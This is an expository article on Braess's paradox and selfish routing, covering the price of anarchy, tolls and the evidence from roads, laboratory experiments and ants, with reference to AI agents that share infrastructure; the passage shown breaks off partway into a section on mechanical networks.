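# Braess's paradox and AI agents that share infrastructure

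## The 1968 result: how a new road can slow every driver

Braess's paradox is the finding that a new road can lengthen every journey on a network, even when the number of drivers stays the same and nobody has to use the new road. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published it in 1968, with an example small enough to check by hand. Writers on AI risk are interested in it because AI agents working for different people compete for shared resources much as drivers compete for road space. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that profit-seeking companies may soon deploy agents that use or manage communication networks, web services and roads. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) used Braess's own numbers to argue that giving every agent more accurate information can leave all of them worse off.

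### Selfish routing and its equilibrium

Each driver in Braess's model picks the route that is quickest for them and ignores the delay this causes others. This behaviour is called selfish routing, and economists call the delay to others a congestion externality. Arthur Cecil Pigou had already used an example of two roads in 1920 to show that drivers who ignore this delay can split inefficiently between the routes.

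In 1952, the traffic researcher J. G. Wardrop described the equilibrium of selfish routing, now called a Wardrop equilibrium. Every route in use takes the same time and no unused route would be quicker, so no driver can shorten their own journey by switching. The model treats traffic as a fluid in which one driver is too small to change the speed on any road. The social optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time, which a central controller would choose if drivers had to obey.

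Braess knew none of this literature. Nagurney and Boyce (2005), in *Preface to “On a Paradox of Traffic Planning”*, relate that a seminar in Münster in 1967 prompted the paper, when Braess was 29, and that Braess had read neither Wardrop nor the 1956 book in which Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten gave Wardrop's criteria a rigorous form. So Braess worked out both concepts independently. The English translation by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger (2005), *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, keeps the original names, "critical" flow for the equilibrium and "optimal" flow for the pattern a planner would want. (Braess judged a pattern by its slowest journey and not by the total, but in the main example the two yardsticks pick the same one.)

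The paper also contains a short mathematical explanation of why the two patterns can differ. Write t(x) for the delay on a link that carries x units of traffic. The social optimum minimises total travel time, which is the sum of x·t(x) over all links. Braess proved that if delays are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, an equilibrium always exists and can be found by minimising a different sum, in which each link contributes the area under its delay curve from zero to x. For a link with delay 10x, the total time is 10x² but the area is only 5x². Drivers who each choose their own fastest route unknowingly minimise the sum of these areas instead of total travel time, and the two quantities differ most on the links where delay climbs fastest.

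The traffic jam in Braess's example is an equilibrium because every driver has found their own best route, but jams can also form when drivers fail to find it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave populations of 50 agents built on GPT language models a routing tip, then added one sentence warning that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

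### The example, step by step

Six units of traffic, where a unit might be a thousand cars an hour, travel from one origin to one destination. Each of the two routes has a steep link, with delay 10x, and a flat link, with delay 50 + x, where x is the traffic on that link. The steep link comes first on one route and last on the other. The routes are equally good, so the traffic splits 3 and 3, and every journey takes 30 + 53 = 83. If more than half the drivers chose one route, it would be slower, and some of them would switch to the other.

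A planner now builds a cross-link with delay 10 + x from the end of the first steep link to the start of the second. Drivers can take both steep links and skip the flat ones. While the cross-link is empty, that journey takes 30 + 10 + 30 = 70, so the first driver to switch saves 13. The table shows how journey times change as others follow.

| Units using the cross-link | Units on each outer route | Outer journey | Cross-link journey | Total travel time |
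|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 83 | 70 | 498 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 87.5 | 81 | 518.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The switching stops when 2 units use each of the three routes. Both steep links then carry 4 units and take 40, the flat links take 52 and the cross-link takes 12. An outer journey takes 40 + 52 and a cross-link journey takes 40 + 12 + 40. Both total 92, so no driver gains by switching back alone. Once about 1.2 units have moved, even the cross-link journey takes longer than the original 83, but the outer routes are slower still, so drivers keep switching until 2 units have moved.

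The loss comes from the delay that each switch causes other drivers. When a link carries 3 units of traffic, each additional unit adds a total of 30 to other drivers' travel time if the link is steep and 3 if it is flat. Traffic on an outer route, which has one link of each kind, therefore adds 33 per unit, while traffic that takes both steep links adds 60. The first drivers to switch save 13 but add another 27 to other drivers' travel time, a net loss of 14.

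Opening the cross-link does not change the social optimum. If y units use the cross-link and the rest divide evenly between the two original routes, total travel time is 498 + 14y + 6.5y², which is smallest when y is zero. A controller would therefore leave the new road empty, and every journey would still take 83. On the web page *A Paradox on Traffic Networks*, Braess says the result is counterintuitive but not a real paradox, and explains it by the difference between an equilibrium and an optimum.

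The cross-link can slow drivers even if they foresee where the switching leads. In a variant in Milchtaich (2001), *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, the draft of a paper that appeared in 2006, the route with the cross-link is quicker than the alternatives whatever everybody else does, so even a driver with perfect foresight has no reason to avoid it. All drivers take it and need 21 minutes, whereas they would need 20 without the cross-link.

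### The effect depends on load

Braess's paper already showed that the result for six units depends on the amount of traffic, since use of the cross-link falls from all drivers at 2 units to none at 20. Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, proved that for given delays on this network the paradox occurs only if traffic is within an intermediate range. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, give this range as 2.58 to 8.89 units for Braess's delays.

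The limits follow from the journey times. Without the cross-link, d units of traffic split evenly and each journey takes 50 + 5.5d. With the cross-link, all drivers use it when d is below about 3.64, and each journey takes 10 + 21d. The cross-link therefore starts to make journeys longer when d passes 80/31, or about 2.58. Above 3.64, some drivers return to the outer routes, and the number on the cross-link falls as demand grows, reaching zero at d = 80/9, or about 8.89.

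| Units of traffic | Journey without the cross-link | Journey with the cross-link |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 52 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73 |
| 4 | 72 | 87.2 |
| 6 | 83 | 92 |
| 8 | 94 | 96.8 |
| 10 | 105 | 105 |

In light traffic the steep links are the fast ones, so a new road that joins them shortens journeys. In heavy traffic, two steep links in a row are so slow that no driver uses the new road. The harm is greatest in between, at 3.64 units of traffic, where the new road raises every journey time from 70 to about 86. It is smaller at the six units Braess used. A planner who measured the new road only at two units would find that it cuts every journey time by 9, and one who measured only at ten units would find that it has no effect.

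The analysis so far holds the amount of traffic fixed. In *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand*, Levinson (2026) let people stay at home when the journey became too slow. In the main case, the cross-link raised the equilibrium journey time from 70.14 to 80.00, and demand fell from 3.66 units to 3.33. Levinson then tested 143 combinations of how long a journey people would tolerate and how quickly that tolerance declined. The link raised journey times in 97 of them, and demand fell in all 97. Lower demand reduces the delay but does not remove the harm, because people who no longer travel bear part of it.

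### Which networks can show it

Braess's network is also called the Wheatstone network. A series-parallel network can be built from single links by joining parts end to end or side by side, with no cross-link. Milchtaich proved that, for a network with one origin and one destination, delays that produce the paradox exist if and only if the network is not series-parallel, in which case it has a Wheatstone network embedded in it.

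The theorem's definition of the paradox covers any change that leaves delays the same or lower on every route, at every level of traffic, but makes the journey longer at equilibrium. Opening a road is the special case in which the delay on one link drops from prohibitive to ordinary. Widening an existing cross-link can also lengthen the journey.

Failing the test means only that some set of delays would cause the paradox. Braess's network fails at any load, but its cross-link does no harm when the load is ten units. Nagurney and Nagurney cite a 1983 analysis in which Steinberg and Zangwill found the paradox about as likely to occur as not, under assumptions they thought reasonable.

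A series-parallel network doesn't guarantee good use of the roads either. Milchtaich's example is a seaside town whose weekend visitors choose between a near beach and a far one on each of two days. If a fraction x of them go to the near beach on a given day, each bears a cost of 2x; if a fraction x go to the far beach, each bears 2 + x. Everybody goes to the near beach on both days and bears a total cost of 4. If half of them went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, everybody would bear 3.5. Yet no closure or extra charge on either beach can, by itself, make all the visitors better off, whereas removing the cross-link does make all of Braess's drivers better off. Selfish routing can therefore be inefficient without Braess's paradox, and the price of anarchy measures how inefficient it is.

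The theorem also assumes that all users have the same delay functions. When these differ, even a series-parallel network can have one equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. In one of Milchtaich's examples, three types of user can settle into an equilibrium where everyone's delay is 3/4 or one where it is 5/6, on the same network with the same delay functions.

Networks are more vulnerable to the paradox when they serve several groups with different destinations. In *A Combinatorial Characterization of Immunity to the Strong Braess Paradox*, Chen, Wang and Yu (2026) describe a single group of users who choose between link c and a route made of links a and b. No improvement to any link can hurt them. Without changing that group's options, they then add a group that can only use a and another that can only use b. If link a is then improved, the original users shift onto the route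 through a and b, which leaves the group confined to b worse off. For a data centre or a network with many kinds of customer, I would put more weight on this example than on the single-origin theorem, because such systems rarely have one origin and one destination.

The theorem describes steady traffic. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016) reports that the paradox can also arise in series-parallel networks when queues build up and drain over time. In *Games with Rational and Herding Players*, Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) model a population in which some users copy the majority instead of comparing routes. In their road example, the paradox appears under a wider set of conditions than it does when all drivers are rational. But a new link can raise efficiency if a planner can steer the crowd's choice.

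### The marginal-cost toll

The oldest remedy leaves the road open and charges drivers for the delay they cause. A marginal-cost toll on each link equals the extra delay that one more driver imposes on the others. This is x·t′(x), where x is the link's traffic at the social optimum and t′(x) is the rate at which delay rises with traffic. Nagurney and Nagurney calculate the tolls for Braess's network. At the optimum, each steep link and each flat link carries 3 units of traffic. Delay rises by 10 per unit on the steep links and by 1 per unit on the flat links, so their tolls are 30 and 3 respectively. The cross-link is empty, so its toll is zero.

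Suppose drivers value a unit of money and a unit of time equally. An outer route now costs them 83 in time plus 33 in money, a total of 116, and the route over the cross-link costs 70 + 60 = 130. Drivers acting in their own interest therefore avoid the new link, and every journey takes 83 again.

Drivers may still dislike the tolls. Their journeys take less than the 92 they took without tolls, but time and toll together come to 116, so drivers gain only if the money returns to them in some form. In this small network, a toll of 13 on the cross-link alone would be cheaper for them. It cancels the time saving that tempted the first driver onto the link, so at six units of traffic nobody pays it. Setting this toll, like setting the full set, requires knowing the delays and the demand. Closing the cross-link requires less knowledge and also restores the journey time of 83, but at two units of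 traffic it would lengthen every journey from 52 to 61. With the toll of 13, those drivers would pay and stay on the cross-link, because 52 + 13 is still less than the 70 that an outer route would take.

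## How much selfish routing can cost, and what limits the loss

In Braess's example, selfish routing makes every journey take 92 when it could take 83. Thirty years later, in *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) asked how much performance the internet can lose because its users and service providers act selfishly, with no authority over them. Computer scientists could already measure how much an algorithm loses by not knowing the future or by having too little computing time, and the two wanted a similar measure for lack of coordination. Earlier work had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium. They compared it with the worst, because without coordination nothing steers users to a good one.

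Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou measured the loss from selfish routing by dividing the cost at the worst equilibrium by the cost at the social optimum. They called this the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou later renamed it the price of anarchy. A ratio of 1 means that selfish choices cause no loss. In their simplest case, two users each send one job over either of two identical links, and the cost is the load on the busier link. If each user picks a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing the odds, but both jobs land on the same link half the time. The busier link therefore carries 1.5 jobs on average, compared with 1 if the users took different links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that 3/2 is the highest possible ratio for two identical links, however many users share them.

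For Braess's six units of traffic, the price of anarchy is 552/498, or about 1.11. When all drivers face the same delays, every Wardrop equilibrium on a network has the same total delay, so the ratio is the same whichever equilibrium is used. The ratio changes with load. At 3.64 units, where the cross-link does the most harm, total delay is 314 at equilibrium and about 252 at the optimum, a ratio of 1.24. The optimum at that load sends only about 0.56 units over the cross-link.

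### The 4/3 bound

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 if every link has an affine delay (ax + b, with a and b nonnegative). The bound holds for networks of any size and shape, with any number of origins and destinations. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, later gave a proof only a few lines long.

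Write x for the equilibrium traffic on a link, x* for the optimal traffic on the same link, and C(x) and C(x*) for the two total travel times. First, freeze every delay at its equilibrium value t(x). All drivers are already on their quickest routes at these delays, so rearranging them into the optimal pattern cannot lower the total:

C(x) = Σ x·t(x) ≤ Σ x*·t(x)

Next, look at a single link, where x*·t(x) = a·x·x* + b·x*. A square is never negative, so (x* − x/2)² ≥ 0, which rearranges to x·x* ≤ x*² + x²/4. Therefore

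x*·t(x) ≤ x*·t(x*) + a·x²/4

The last term is at most a quarter of x·t(x), the link's total travel time at equilibrium. Summing over all links gives C(x) ≤ C(x*) + C(x)/4, so C(x) ≤ (4/3)·C(x*).

For six units of traffic on Braess's network, this argument shows that the total delay at equilibrium is at most 664. The actual total is 552. The bound is exact only if the optimum puts half as much traffic as the equilibrium does on every link whose delay rises with traffic, and if no link used at equilibrium has a fixed part to its delay.

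Pigou's two-road example meets both conditions. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers on it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everybody takes it and needs an hour. If half the drivers moved to the first road, they would still need an hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The average would fall to 3/4 of an hour, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3, and no bound below 4/3 can hold for all networks with affine delays.

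The loss in Pigou's example depends on one road having a fixed delay while the other slows with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos also showed that selfish routing is optimal if every link's delay is proportional to its traffic.

The 4/3 bound assumes that a link can accept any amount of traffic. When links have hard limits, the loss can depend on which equilibrium the users reach. Correa and colleagues give an example with hard limits on two links. In one equilibrium, half the traffic takes a route that fills both links, which leaves the other half with a detour of length M. Nobody can switch, because the better routes are full. The total delay is (M + 1)/2, against 3/2 at the optimum, so the ratio grows without limit as the detour gets longer. The optimum is also an equilibrium in this example, and Correa and colleagues proved that when delays are affine, the total delay in the best equilibrium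 is always at most 4/3 of the optimum.

### Steep delays and queues

Suppose the second of Pigou's roads takes x^p hours instead of x. Everybody still uses it, and the trip still takes an hour. But if p is large, moving a small fraction of drivers to the other road nearly eliminates the delay on the second, so the optimal average travel time approaches zero as p grows. The price of anarchy therefore has no upper limit if delays can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic.

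Roughgarden (2007), in *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy*, explains that the worst case depends on the kind of delay and hardly at all on the network's layout. For most kinds of delay, two parallel links are enough to produce the worst case. When delay is a polynomial of degree p with no negative coefficients, the highest possible price of anarchy is 1/(1 − p·(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)). It is about 2.15 for degree 4, which transport planners often use.

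The loss from selfish routing is harder to bound in computer networks because their delays come largely from queues. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and service times, a link with capacity u and traffic x has delay 1/(u − x). Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity multiplies the delay by ten. No single bound covers all loads, but Roughgarden gives a bound for networks in which any link could carry all the traffic alone. If total traffic is a fraction r of the smallest link's capacity, the bound is (1 + 1/√(1 − r))/2.

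| Delay on the links | Highest possible price of anarchy |
|---|---|
| Affine | 1.33 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 1.63 |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 2.15 |
| Queue, traffic at 50% of the smallest link's capacity | 1.21 |
| Queue, 90% | 2.08 |
| Queue, 99% | 5.50 |

A different guarantee holds for all of these delays. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that selfish routing never causes more total delay than optimal routing of twice as much traffic. Their proof raises the delay on each link to at least its equilibrium value, even when the link is empty. Every route then takes at least as long as an equilibrium journey, so the total delay for twice the traffic is at least 2C, where C is the total delay at equilibrium. Raising the link delays adds at most C to the total for twice the traffic, so with the original delays that total is at least 2C − C = C.

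For queues, therefore, selfish routing with every link's capacity doubled causes no more total delay than optimal routing on the original network. This means that doubling every link's capacity cannot trigger Braess's paradox, although expanding a single link can. The guarantee is weak for an operator who cannot add that much capacity. The theorem allows selfish routing to cause up to ten times the total delay of optimal routing with only 10% more traffic.

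### How severe the paradox can be

The price of anarchy compares the travel times of selfish drivers with those of drivers who follow optimal assigned routes on the same network. To measure Braess's paradox, Roughgarden takes the ratio of selfish drivers' travel time on the full network to their travel time on the best network obtainable by closing links. In Pigou's example this ratio is 1, because closing links doesn't help.

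Closing links can never reduce equilibrium travel time by a larger factor than a planner could by routing all the traffic, because the planner could leave the same links empty and reproduce any traffic pattern on the smaller network. With affine delays, the planner can reduce travel time by a factor of at most 4/3, so the same limit applies to closing links. A simplified Braess network reaches that limit. Each of its two routes has one link with delay x, where x is the traffic on that link, and one with a constant delay of 1. A cross-link with no delay connects the routes. When one unit of traffic uses the network, the equilibrium travel time is 2 with the cross-link and 3/2 without it.

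For general delays, if all drivers share an origin and a destination, closing k links can cut the journey time by a factor of at most k + 1, so closing one link can at most halve it. Since the size of the network limits the number of links worth closing, the overall limit for a network of n junctions is n/2, rounded down. Roughgarden describes networks that reach this limit. In one with eight junctions, removing three links cuts every driver's journey time from 4 to 1. The delays in that network are contrived, since some links take no time until they carry three quarters of a unit of traffic and then slow sharply.

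The loss can be far greater in networks with two groups of users. Opening a single link can raise the two groups' journey times from 0 and 1 to consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially with the size of the network. This again requires delays that rise steeply with traffic, because with affine delays no closure can shorten every group's journey time by a factor of more than 4/3.

### Players who learn

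So far we have assumed that each driver is too small to affect the traffic, but a company that sends large jobs to a few servers does affect delays. With finitely many such players, the limit for affine delays rises from 4/3 to 5/2. An example with three players reaches this limit. Each player owns an A server and a B server, and a server's delay equals the number of players using it. A player can use their own two servers, or instead use both of the other players' A servers and the next player's B server. If all use their own servers, each has a total delay of 2. If all use the alternative, each A server has two users and each B server has one, so each player has a total delay of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A player who switched back alone would share their A server with two others and their B server with one, for a total delay of 3 + 2 = 5, so nobody gains by switching.

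Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, sets out the proof that the ratio can go no higher. At equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by switching alone to the route they would have at the optimum. Consider a link with z players at equilibrium and y at the optimum. Each of the y players who considered switching to it would find at most z + 1 players there, including themselves. For whole numbers, y(z + 1) is at most (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². Summing over links and players then gives

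equilibrium cost ≤ (5/3) × optimal cost + (1/3) × equilibrium cost

which rearranges to a ratio of 5/2.

This proof uses the equilibrium only once, to compare each player's cost with that of one fixed alternative. The rest of the argument holds for any combination of choices. In any outcome, each player would face some cost by switching alone to their choice in the optimal outcome. Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if these costs always add up to at most λ times the optimal cost plus μ times the current cost. The ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is then at most λ/(1 − μ), and the best bound this method can give is called the robust price of anarchy.

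The method extends to players who never reach an equilibrium. Under no-regret learning, a player's average delay ends up no higher than that of the best single fixed route in hindsight. The player's route at the social optimum is one such fixed route, so the comparison that held at equilibrium still holds on average over time. When the delay on each link is an affine function of its traffic, the average total delay is at most 2.5 times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks as play continues. Simple learning algorithms achieve no regret without knowing the network or the other players' aims. The bound also loosens gradually when players are careless. If they stop looking for better routes once no switch would cut their delay by more than about a tenth, it rises from 2.5 to roughly 2.9.

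Players with no regret may still be far from the best outcome. In Roughgarden's example, four players use six identical servers, each with a delay equal to its number of users. If each player had a separate server, every player's delay would be 1. Suppose instead that the players keep rotating among the servers but use only three at a time, so that two players always share one. Their average delay is then 1.5. If the rotation covers the right combinations evenly, no player would have had a lower average delay by staying on any one server. The players can therefore rotate forever with zero regret, with an average delay 50% higher than necessary.

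*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) strengthens this concern by proving that play can remain chaotic in very small games even under a stricter form of low regret. It also finds that the worst equilibria behind the bounds are unstable. A single move can undo the equilibrium in the three-player example, because once one player returns to their own servers, each of the others saves 2 by doing the same. The bound of 5/2 may therefore overstate the inefficiency learners usually end up with, and it doesn't limit how much costs swing along the way. The paper also proves that the price of anarchy becomes unbounded if a or b may be negative, even when every delay stays positive.

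*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) studies a Braess network with two origins and 100 agents at each. Without learning, the new link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400 while the optimum stays at 300, so the price of anarchy rises from 1 to 1.33. The paper then simulates agents that choose routes by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which each agent updates its estimate of every route's cost and occasionally tries a route at random. When all agents learn at the same rate, the total cost settles between the optimum and the equilibrium, so they avoid only part of the loss from the new link.

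When agents from one origin learned faster, they kept shorter journeys at the expense of the slower learners, although the overall inefficiency was similar. Michailidis and colleagues also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where the computed equilibrium was optimal both with and without a hypothetical new line. But when the line was added and agents learned at different rates, some simulations settled above the optimal cost. A price of anarchy of 1 means that the equilibrium is optimal, but Q-learning does not guarantee that agents will reach it.

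### Controlling part of the traffic

Marginal-cost tolls can restore the optimum, but they require a charge on every congested link. In Stackelberg routing, a planner instead controls a share of the traffic and lets the rest choose selfishly. In Pigou's example, a planner who controls half the drivers can achieve the optimum by sending them all down the fixed road, but those drivers then need an hour while the others need half an hour.

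On Braess's network, the benefit depends on which routes the planner chooses. Suppose the planner controls 3 of the 6 units. Spreading them evenly over the two outer routes changes nothing, because the free drivers rearrange themselves until 2 units again use each route and everybody needs 92. Sending all 3 units down one outer route lowers the total from 552 to about 527. About 1.1 units of free traffic then use the cross-link, and the rest take the other outer route. The free drivers need only 82, less than before the cross-link opened, but the controlled drivers need 94, so the planner would need real authority over them or would have to compensate them.

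For networks of parallel links, Roughgarden proved that a planner who controls a fraction γ of the traffic can keep the total delay within 1/γ times the minimum, however each link's delay grows with traffic. Controlling half the traffic therefore guarantees at most twice the minimum delay, and controlling a tenth guarantees at most ten times. No better guarantee is possible, because the traffic the planner doesn't control can be enough to fill the fast link. The guarantee fails for some networks that are not parallel, and no useful bound of this kind exists for networks with several origins and destinations. Even on parallel links, finding the planner's best routing is computationally hard, although efficient methods can come close.

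### Finding the links to close

Closing harmful links requires neither tolls nor control over drivers, but somebody has to find those links. Roughgarden (2006), in *On the severity of Braess's Paradox*, proved that finding them is hard even with affine delays and a single origin and destination. In such networks, leaving every link open guarantees a journey time at most 4/3 of the best that closures could achieve. No efficient algorithm can guarantee anything better on all of these networks unless P = NP, which would mean that a huge class of apparently intractable problems has fast solutions. For general delays on n junctions, leaving every link open guarantees a journey time at most n/2 (rounded down) times the best, and again no efficient algorithm can improve on that guarantee unless P = NP.

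The proof starts from a problem known to be hard, deciding whether two pairs of points in a network can be joined by paths that never meet. Roughgarden turns this into a traffic problem by adding an origin, a destination and four links with delays of x or 1, and making every original link instantaneous. If such paths exist, closing the other original links gives a journey time of 3/2; otherwise the journey time is at least 2 whichever links are closed. An algorithm that always came within a factor of less than 4/3 of the best journey time would therefore also solve the path problem.

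The result concerns the worst networks, so an operator may still find useful closures on an ordinary one. The equilibrium after any given closure is easy to compute by minimising the sum of areas that Braess used. Checking every combination is hard, because a network with 30 links has more than a billion possible sets of closures.

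## Evidence from roads, physical networks and navigation apps

A few road closures that cities made for their own reasons have become the standard examples of Braess's paradox. Stuttgart invested in its road network in the late 1960s, but traffic did not improve until the city closed a section of new road. New York closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and congestion in the area fell. Seoul removed the Cheonggye Expressway to restore the stream beneath it, and traffic around the city sped up. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) describes the field evidence as mostly anecdotal.

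### Road closures and induced demand

A closure demonstrates the paradox only if journeys get faster while the same people make the same trips. In each of the three cities, something else may explain the improvement. The New York closure was on Earth Day 1990, a Sunday, and drivers who had heard about it could stay away for the day. Seoul reformed its bus system at about the same time as its closure, which gave drivers a reason to leave their cars at home. The Stuttgart case comes from a short passage in a 1969 book by W. Knödel, which later writers have mostly repeated.

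People also confuse the paradox with induced demand, in which a new road attracts new trips. *Braess's paradox and generated traffic*, a page by the transport consultancy Veitch Lister, attributes those trips to people who stop avoiding the peak, switch from public transport or choose a more distant destination, and to drivers from outside the area. In Braess's example, the number of drivers stays the same, and the extra delay comes entirely from drivers changing routes.

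Counting trips helps to distinguish Braess's paradox from induced demand. When Levinson let people stay at home, demand fell in every case where the new link made journeys longer. A new road that does harm through the paradox should therefore reduce the total number of trips, whereas induced demand increases it. Closing a road should have the opposite effects. In Rouen, a fire destroyed a bridge in 2012. Over the next two years, drivers used the other bridges more, but the total number of cars crossing the river fell. That looks like induced demand in reverse, because under the paradox, losing the bridge would have made crossing quicker and given nobody a reason to stop.

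### Estimates for whole cities

Researchers can hold demand fixed by simulating traffic. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, built models of the main roads of Boston, London and New York from Google Maps. They estimated each road's capacity from its number of lanes and let delay rise with the tenth power of traffic, a curve fitted to measurements. They then sent all the traffic in each city from one origin to one destination, such as Harvard Square to Boston Common, and computed the equilibrium and the social optimum. Finally, they closed the links one at a time.

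| City | Links in the model | Highest price of anarchy | Links whose closure shortens the journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 246 | 1.30 | 6 |
| London | 217 | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York | 319 | 1.28 | 12 |

For delays of degree 10, the worst-case formula gives a limit of about 3.5, so these networks are far from the worst possible. Boston reaches its highest value at 10,000 vehicles an hour, which Youn and colleagues consider realistic. But the model assumes that all traffic makes the same trip, which is not true of any real city. A link that slows drivers between Harvard Square and Boston Common may be valuable to people going elsewhere, and Youn and colleagues acknowledge that other endpoints could change the list of harmful links. The study identifies closures worth testing, but it modeled traffic and did not observe real drivers.

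*The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that the price of anarchy in the three models is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. This pattern resembles the load range in Braess's own example, but it doesn't hold for every network. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) constructs simple networks of parallel links in which the price of anarchy stays above 1 at every level of traffic.

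*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) used measured traffic data from Eastern Massachusetts to infer where drivers were going and how delay rose with traffic, and then computed the optimum. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017), which followed individual travellers in Singapore, reports that the average price of anarchy in the Massachusetts study was about 1.5.

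The travellers were 15,875 students at 89 schools, who carried sensors that recorded their position every 13 seconds. Monnot and colleagues divided the total time of the students' morning trips by the total time Google Directions gave for the best routes. The ratio was between 1.11 and 1.22, depending on whether Google's times were for heavy or light traffic. It was about 1 for students on public transport. For students who went by car, it was 1.40 against heavy traffic and 1.94 against light traffic. The average car trip took about 27 minutes, compared with 19.5 minutes for Google's routes in heavy traffic and 14 minutes in light traffic.

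Neither of Google's times is a social optimum. The light-traffic times come from a Sunday morning, when the roads are nearly empty, and no planner could achieve them for everybody going to school on a weekday. *When is selfish routing bad?* therefore treats the Singapore figure as an upper estimate and concludes that the true price of anarchy is probably lower. The heavy-traffic times are for the quickest route through the existing congestion, which a perfectly selfish driver would take. Selfish routing therefore doesn't explain why some students take longer than that. They may have chosen a poor route or stopped on the way, or the data may contain an error.

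Monnot and colleagues also compared each student with the fastest one who left the same neighbourhood for the same school within the same 20 minutes, using the same kind of transport. The median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer, excluding the fastest students and the most extreme 5% of gaps. Yet among students who used the same kind of transport every day, about 94% also kept to the same route. Stable habits are therefore weak evidence of a Wardrop equilibrium, in which these gaps would be close to zero.

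These ratios don't measure Braess's paradox, since selfish routing can waste time even on a network where no closure would help. The paradox may still be common. Gisches and Rapoport cite a proof by Valiant and Roughgarden that, in random networks with random affine delays, the probability that some closure would cut travel time approaches one as the network grows. But real street networks are not random, and a planner would still have to find the right closure.

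### Controlled tests with people and ants

In a laboratory, experimenters can fix both the demand and the delays, and pay people to care only about their travel cost. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, did this with groups of 18 students. Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game*, describe the set-up in detail. Each of two routes had one link that cost each user 10 points times the number of players on it, and another that always cost 210. With 9 players on each route, everybody paid 300. The experimenters then added a free cross-link that let players take both congestible links. Each of these cost at most 180, less than the 210 for a fixed-cost link, so the new route was best whatever the others did. If all 18 took it, everybody paid 360.

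Three groups played 40 rounds without the cross-link and then 40 with it, and three groups played in the reverse order. After each round, the players learned how many people had taken each route. Players started each round with 420 points and kept what remained after points were deducted for the journey. At equilibrium, the cross-link cut their earnings from 120 points a round to 60. The order made no difference, and by the fortieth round with the link, every player in all six groups was using it.

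Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan and asked them which network they preferred. Before trying the cross-link, 83 wanted it, but after 40 rounds with it, only 10 did. The experimenters then removed the link, and earnings returned to almost exactly their earlier level. The students had learned that the link was bad for them, but almost all of them kept using it while it was open.

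Because the new route was always best for the individual, this experiment tests whether people follow an obvious incentive more than whether they can find an equilibrium. Gisches and Rapoport made the choice harder. They had ten groups of 18 play 60 rounds on a network with four routes and 60 rounds on the same network with two free links added. The new routes were not always best, because the congestible links could become slower than the fixed ones. Adding the links raised the equilibrium cost from 190 to 240, and the groups' choices still converged to equilibrium on both networks. These experiments are strong evidence that people behave as Braess assumed when the conditions for the paradox hold. They cannot show how often real roads meet those conditions, because the experimenters chose delays that met them.

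Ants provide a test of Braess's paradox without money or selfish aims. When a colony of the Indian ant *Diacamma indicum* has to move, a few leaders guide the others to the new nest one at a time, walking back alone for the next. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) gave colonies two routes, each made of a short, narrow section and a long, wide one. Ants walking in opposite directions slow each other down on the narrow sections. Eight colonies had only these two routes, and eight others also had a bridge joining the two narrow sections. With the bridge, most leaders preferred the shortest route, which used both narrow sections, and the colonies took significantly more time per ant to move.

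Das Bairagya and colleagues explain this without assuming that the ants reason strategically. In their model, a leader at first wanders at random, which is most likely to bring it to the new nest by the shortest path. On later trips, it has a probability of about 0.69 of reusing a path it knows. Simulated colonies that followed this rule chose routes much as the real ones did.

The layout took trial and error, so the experiment shows that the effect is possible in ants but not whether it occurs in nature. It also fits the definition of the paradox only loosely, because Braess's drivers use the new road when it is the quickest for them at that moment, while the ants in the model don't compare travel times. The result is still a useful warning for anyone designing a fleet of cooperative agents, because agents with a common goal can overload a shortcut if each follows a simple rule that ignores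 congestion.

### Weights, power grids and electrons

The effect also occurs in systems that involve no choices. In *Paradoxical behaviour of mechanical and electrical networks*, Cohen and Horowitz (1991) describe a hanging weight that rises when somebody cuts a string holding it up. A spring hangs from a support, a 3/8-metre linking string hangs from the spring, and a second, identical spring hangs from the string and carries the weight. One metre-long safety string runs from the support to the top of the lower spring, and another runs from the bottom of the upper spring to the weight.

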